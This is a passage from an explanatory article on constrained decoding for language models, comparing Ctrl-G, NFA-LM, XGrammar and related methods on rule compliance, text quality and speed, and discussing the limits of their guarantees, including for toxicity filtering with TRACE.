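An NFA can follow several paths at once. At each keyword, it can start a path that counts the next two tokens, in case this keyword is the third token from the end. The NFA accepts if the text ends exactly when one of these counts is complete. Four states are enough if the keyword must be third from the end, and 21 if it must be twentieth.

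Sun and Meel used small HMMs with 128 hidden states and allowed up to 64 tokens. With a million DFA states, Ctrl-G's tables would still have 8.6 billion entries and, at four bytes each, take up 34 of the GPU's 48 gigabytes. An HMM the size of the one in the story-editing study would need 256 times as much memory.

Sun and Meel's system, NFA-LM, estimates the completion probability from random samples of compliant endings, which it collects for each pair of NFA state and hidden state. The same ending can follow several paths through an NFA, so NFA-LM assigns each ending to a single path to avoid counting it more than once. It repeats the estimate several times and takes the median.

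They ran the steering methods on two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, with a limit of 256 seconds per text. For comparison, they put the rule in the prompt for both models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and they also tested XGrammar, a masking library. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the texts from 1 to 4.

| Method | Model | Success rate | Average time (seconds) | Quality of compliant texts |
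|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.2% | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Prompt only | Qwen3.5-2B | 38.0% | 1.0 | 1.89 |
| Prompt only | Gemma-4-E2B | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| XGrammar | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 152.6 | 2.58 |
| Ctrl-G | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 27.7 | 2.44 |
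| NFA-LM | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G finished fewer tasks than Gemma completed correctly without steering. When Ctrl-G failed, it ran out of time or memory and returned nothing, mostly on the larger rules, whereas Gemma returned a text that broke the rule. The success rate counts both as failures, although for some uses a missing answer is much better than a wrong one.

The quality averages aren't directly comparable because each covers only the texts that satisfied the rule. Ctrl-G's 2.71 comes mostly from the smaller rules, while NFA-LM's 2.48 covers all 500. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's higher score to its exact calculation of the HMM's completion probability, which NFA-LM only approximates. But they also found that NFA-LM's estimates were off by at most about 0.3% in the 232 cases they could check, so Ctrl-G's easier set of rules seems a more likely explanation.

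XGrammar and NFA-LM both completed all 500 tasks, so their scores are directly comparable. The scores again show the weakness of masking. One rule required a keyword on both sides of the word "and". XGrammar wrote a good sentence about an actress who "uses an iron to curl her hair", then repeated "end" 46 times and added "and uses" just before the length limit. NFA-LM continued the same sentence with "and uses the style in the film".

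GPT-5.6 Luna's 61.2% probably understates what a strong model could do. The prompt gave Luna the raw regular expression without explaining it in English. Luna also wasn't OpenAI's best model of that generation. On a coding test from the web-framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), it scored 73% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84%. Sun and Meel also didn't try generate-and-check, although Luna took 1.9 seconds per text and could have made about fifteen attempts in the time NFA-LM took for one.

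### Function calls, database queries and robot plans

DFAs can also become too large in everyday programming tasks. Dang and colleagues built automata for the grammar of SQL, the standard language for database queries. The character-level NFA had about 8,000 states and the DFA 57,000. Ctrl-G needs token-level automata. At that level, the NFA had about 32,000 states, and the program ran out of memory while building the DFA.

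They then combined the automata with an HMM, much as Ctrl-G does, and compared this with masking on Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods ran several drafts in parallel, repeatedly dropping weak drafts and copying strong ones. The differences in accuracy were modest. On function calls, where the model has to request data from another program in a fixed format, 71.6% of answers were correct with the HMM and 69.7% with masking when each used 16 drafts. On SQL, the HMM version scored 69.1% to masking's 67.2% with eight drafts, but 56.2% to masking's 59.8% with a single draft. The largest HMM made generation ten times slower, while masking slowed it by 8%. For function calls, generate-and-check was practical enough for Dang and colleagues to use it as their reference standard.

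An extension of Ctrl-G had a much bigger lead over larger models on household-robot plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used this extension, Meta-Ctrl, to steer Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. The share of plans that reached the goal rose from 21.3% to 90.4%, compared with 71.5% for GPT-4o and 76.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simple search through the same rules, with no language model, reached 83.8%, so most of the lead comes from the knowledge that the team wrote into the rules. Meta-Ctrl did worse than OpenAI's o1-preview on tasks from the BEHAVIOR benchmark, reaching 34% compared with 81%.

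### Current models on similar rules

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between Ctrl-G and the strongest current models on keyphrase and word-count rules. The nearest evidence comes from IFBench, which tests models alone on 58 kinds of instruction that a program can check, a much wider range than keywords and length. xAI's Grok 4.3 has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%, which means it misses about one instruction in six.

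Exact word counts seem harder. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on answering short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. When the prompt said "Answer using exactly N words", they hit the target 49.5% of the time, and their answers were off by an average of 0.71 words. A DFA that counts to 12 is tiny, so Ctrl-G could enforce this rule every time. But GPT-5.5 was tested with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer, count the words and correct it before replying.

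## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Ctrl-G guarantees that every finished text satisfies the rule its DFA encodes. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how well the HMM approximates the base model, so the guarantee doesn't cover how natural, varied or true the text is.

### The proof and its conditions

As in GeLaTo, Ctrl-G never draws a token after which no continuation can satisfy the rule, because that token's completion probability is exactly zero. Van den Broeck states the guarantee this way, in one line, on his slides. Every token that Ctrl-G draws, including the last, has a positive completion probability. After the last token, that probability is 1 if the DFA is in an accept state and 0 if it isn't, so the DFA must have accepted the text.

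Ctrl-G also cannot get stuck partway through a text. The completion probability before a token is an average of the completion probabilities after each possible token, so if it is positive, at least one of those must be positive too. Base models give every token a nonzero probability, so Ctrl-G can draw a token that keeps the completion probability positive.

The guarantee depends only on whether a completion probability is zero, not on how large it is, so compliance alone doesn't require an HMM. Dang and colleagues built a version without one, called globally constrained decoding, whose tables record only whether the automaton can still reach an accept state in the tokens that remain. Ordinary masking checks whether a compliant text of any length exists. On JSON function calls, with 16 drafts in parallel, masking satisfied the rule in 95.4% of cases, while globally constrained decoding satisfied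 it in all of them and was barely slower.

The guarantee does have conditions:

- Some text within the token budget must satisfy the rule. No text can contain 40 words in 30 tokens, or both include and avoid the same phrase.
- The HMM must give at least one such text a positive probability. Training sets the emission probabilities from counts, so a token that never occurs in the sampled texts can end up with a probability of zero in every hidden state. A rule that requires a rare name containing that token then looks impossible. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this.
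- Generation must run to the end of the text. Halfway through, the DFA may not have reached an accept state, so a program that stops early can return a text that breaks the rule.
- No other sampling setting may remove all the permitted tokens. Many programs discard the base model's least likely tokens before drawing. In the earlier three-token example, only "gets" can follow "other". If the base model gives "gets" a probability of 0.1, a cutoff that keeps the likeliest tokens up to a total of 90% can discard it. Applying the cutoff after Ctrl-G's adjustment is safe, because the likeliest permitted token always survives.

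Stopping early is the most dangerous mistake because the program returns text as usual. In the other cases, every token has zero probability, and the program would normally stop with an error.

### Tokens and meanings

A DFA checks tokens without access to their meaning. Van den Broeck (2026), in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, gives the task of using "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. One of Ctrl-G's answers is "A pair of frisbee players are caught in a dog fight". The words are in the right order, but the sentence doesn't describe a dog or anyone catching anything. This is harmless in a word game, but it would matter more for a medical chatbot that had to include "consult a doctor", since "there is no need to consult a doctor" also satisfies the constraint.

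Even a rule about spelling can go wrong, because a model can usually write the same word in several ways. For example, the vocabulary might contain "winter" as one token and also "win" and "ter". The base model nearly always uses the single token, but it can also use the other two, and a DFA written only for the single token would not recognize them as the same word.

If the text must include "winter", the DFA is too strict because it doesn't count the word when the model writes it as the tokens "win" and "ter". Ctrl-G then makes the model write the word again, which may read badly, but every text the DFA accepts contains "winter".

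A DFA that bans "winter" by blocking only its single token still accepts "win" followed by "ter", so the banned word can appear in text that counts as compliant. Blocking the single token makes this split more likely, because its probability is redistributed among the remaining tokens, including "win". A ban therefore has to cover every way of splitting the word into tokens. One method is to write the rule as a DFA over characters, then trace each token's characters through it to find the state the token leads to.

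The same problem affects more complex rules. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, extend Ctrl-G's approach to programming languages, whose brackets can be nested to any depth. Their system, PASTA-G, replaces the DFA with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to track open brackets. A DFA can imitate this for texts of limited length, but in their test Ctrl-G's tables grew exponentially with the length, while PASTA-G's grew linearly. They checked PASTA-G's probabilities against brute-force sums on tiny random HMMs, with texts of up to ten tokens. They write that steering language models more widely will first require dealing with tokenizers that split or merge a grammar's symbols. For instance, most grammars for English treat a space as a separate symbol, while most language models join it to a word.

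### Obeying the rule without matching the target distribution

The guarantee determines which texts can appear, but how often each one appears depends on the completion probabilities. Dang and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong when a method ignores them. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one digit must be 1. The compliant texts are 001, 010 and 100, so each should appear a third of the time. Masking allows either digit at the start, so half the texts begin with 1. The only compliant text that begins with 1 is 100, so 100 appears half the time and the other two a quarter each. Multiplying the first digit's probabilities by the exact completion probabilities, 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, restores the correct shares.

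Ctrl-G uses the HMM's completion probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose that in the three-token example the base model's true values were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the HMM's 0.523, 0.139 and 0.114:

| First token | Base model | True completion probability | Target distribution | Ctrl-G | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gets | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
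| other | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Ctrl-G would begin with "gets" four times as often as it should, and masking would come closer to the target. Ctrl-G would still satisfy the rule every time, so a 100% success rate is not evidence that the distribution is right.

### Correcting the distribution with several drafts

Dang, Van den Broeck and their co-authors correct the bias with sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind the parallel drafts in their tests. At each step, the program:

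1. draws a next token for every draft from a convenient distribution, called the proposal;
2. gives each draft a weight, which is higher if the proposal produces that draft less often than the target distribution would;
3. draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some drafts disappear and others are copied.

This works because the program can weight a finished draft without the true completion probability. Among compliant texts, the target distribution is proportional to the base model's probability for the whole text, which the program can compute once the text is complete. In the three-token example with Ctrl-G as the proposal, texts that begin with "other" would on average get about seven times the weight of texts that begin with "gets", which cancels the bias.

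With enough drafts, the output converges to the target distribution whatever the proposal, but a poor proposal needs more of them. Earlier work used masking. Dang and colleagues used a mixture of the base model's next-token probabilities and those of an HMM restricted to compliant texts. These are their results for JSON function calls with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 16 drafts |
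|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 66.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| HMM with 1,024 hidden states | 65.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| HMM with 16,384 hidden states | 66.5% | 70.5% | 71.6% |

Four drafts with either HMM were more accurate than 16 drafts with masking. The larger HMM was 1.1 points better than the smaller one with a single draft but only 0.1 points better with 16, so reweighting makes up for most of a small HMM's inaccuracy. The smaller HMM also slowed generation only about threefold, compared with tenfold for the larger one. On database queries, the HMM helped little. With eight drafts, budget-aware masking without an HMM came within 0.1 points of the HMM version.

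### The gap between the HMM and the base model

Sun and Meel prove a bound on the output distribution of NFA-LM, which estimates the HMM's completion probability by sampling. If each estimate has a relative error of at most ε, then for texts of n tokens the distribution is within a total variation distance of nε from the one that exact HMM probabilities would give. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In their experiments ε was 0.1 and n was up to 64, so the bound can be as high as 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. With the largest error they measured, about 0.3%, the formula gives about 0.2.

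Even a tight bound would not solve the main problem, as Sun and Meel acknowledge, because their theorem compares NFA-LM with exact HMM guidance and does not limit how much the HMM differs from the language model. In the three-token example, a tight bound would keep the output close to Ctrl-G's 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, however far those are from the target.

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* shows how large this difference can be. Given "they fired the coach after just one", GPT-2 should give high probability to words such as "season" or "game". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed an ordinary HMM's predictions. When the paper's neural network estimated the hidden state, "season" and "game" became much more likely after "coach". The network reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

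The effect on steered text is harder to judge. On CommonGen, BLEU-4 rose from 29.0 with a standard HMM to 32.1, but Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger HMM.

The HMM also carries information from the earlier text only through its current hidden state. The paper proves that this limits the information to the logarithm of the number of states, and no such network can remove that limit. For the 32,768 states of Ctrl-G's largest HMMs, the limit is 15 bits, about as much as it takes to pick one word from a vocabulary of that size.

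### Correct reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a rule about the form of an answer could make it more accurate. They gave TULU2-7B, the model from the story-editing study, 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and asked it to reason step by step. On 293 problems, the model didn't use all the numbers in the question. For these, Ctrl-G forced every number to appear somewhere in the reasoning.

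In one example Van den Broeck shows, someone buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Without steering, the model never used the $5 and answered 24. With Ctrl-G, it correctly calculated that a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64.

Accuracy on the 293 problems, with the most common of 16 answers taken for each, rose by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%, or from about 73 correct answers to 83. The difference is small enough that luck could explain much of it. Even though it mentioned every number, the model still got more than 70% of the problems wrong. Zhang and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it does suggest that a rule can prompt a model to consider something it would have left out, though a DFA cannot control how the model then uses the number.

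### Alignment and toxic text

In a May 2025 talk, Van den Broeck asked whether reasoning algorithms can "provide a path to language model alignment, safety", where alignment means making a model behave as people intend. A list of banned phrases is the easy case because a DFA can encode it, and Zhang and colleagues had already suggested this as a future use of Ctrl-G. But a text can be abusive without containing any listed phrase, and it can quote a slur to condemn it. Deception is harder still, because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and a lie in another.

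For toxicity, his slides replace the DFA and its rule with a "soft" attribute that a text has to some degree. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes the resulting system, TRACE, which keeps the HMM but scores each finished text from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). It then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the average score of the possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the HMM. In the paper's example, the text begins "It's a pain", and the base model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" 0.1. Many continuations of "in" are crude, so its average score is 0.1, while the average for "to" is 0.8. The products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "to" becomes more likely than "in".

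The average is only feasible to compute if the score has a simple form. TRACE gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. The backward calculation then resembles Ctrl-G's, with weights in place of DFA states:

$$E_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\; E_{t+1}(z') \sum_x p(x \mid z')\, w(x)$$

Here $E_t(z)$ is the expected product of the weights still to come when the HMM is in hidden state z, and $E_n(z)$ is 1.

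This change removes the guarantee, because Ctrl-G's proof depends on completion probabilities of exactly zero, and a token with a low but positive score can still be generated. Setting a token's weight to zero would ban it outright, but that is equivalent to a banned-word list. The score can also be wrong, since a product of weights ignores word order. For example, "I don't hate you, I love you" and "I don't love you, I hate you" get the same score because they contain the same words.

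TRACE nevertheless worked well on the standard test. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT2-large continue 10,000 prompts 25 times each and scored the results with Perspective, Google's toxicity-rating service. TRACE cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25.4% to 1.6%, which still leaves 160 prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of retraining a model on preferred answers, reached 2.6% and produced noticeably more repetitive text. TRACE made generation about 20% slower, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took around ten seconds.

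Most of the improvement came from exaggerating the scores. With unmodified scores, TRACE only reduced the share to 19.6%. Pushing the training scores towards 0 and 1 reduced it to 2.6%, and also doing this to the expected scores during generation reduced it to 1.6%. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model rose from 25.6 to 29.8, a rough sign of lower fluency. Switching to a better HMM, the context-aware one from *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, only reduced the share to 1.5%, which suggests that the simple score is now a greater limitation than the HMM.

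At the end of his May 2025 talk, Van den Broeck answered two of its three questions, about the purpose and design of reasoning algorithms, but not the one about alignment. He asked that question again in September. *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) describes symbolic reasoning as correct on all problems but limited in scope, and transformers, the networks behind language models, as correct on many problems and unlimited in scope. In February 2026, Van den Broeck presented TRACE under the heading "Alignment" and warned that a model can easily avoid toxicity by repeating one bland response or writing gibberish.

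His talks also include a case where a hard rule may suit safety better. A model learns from records of past situations, actions and rewards, then chooses new actions under a constraint that can restrict it to a set of safe actions. An action is either in that set or not, which gives the yes-or-no condition a DFA requires, but someone must first decide which actions are safe.
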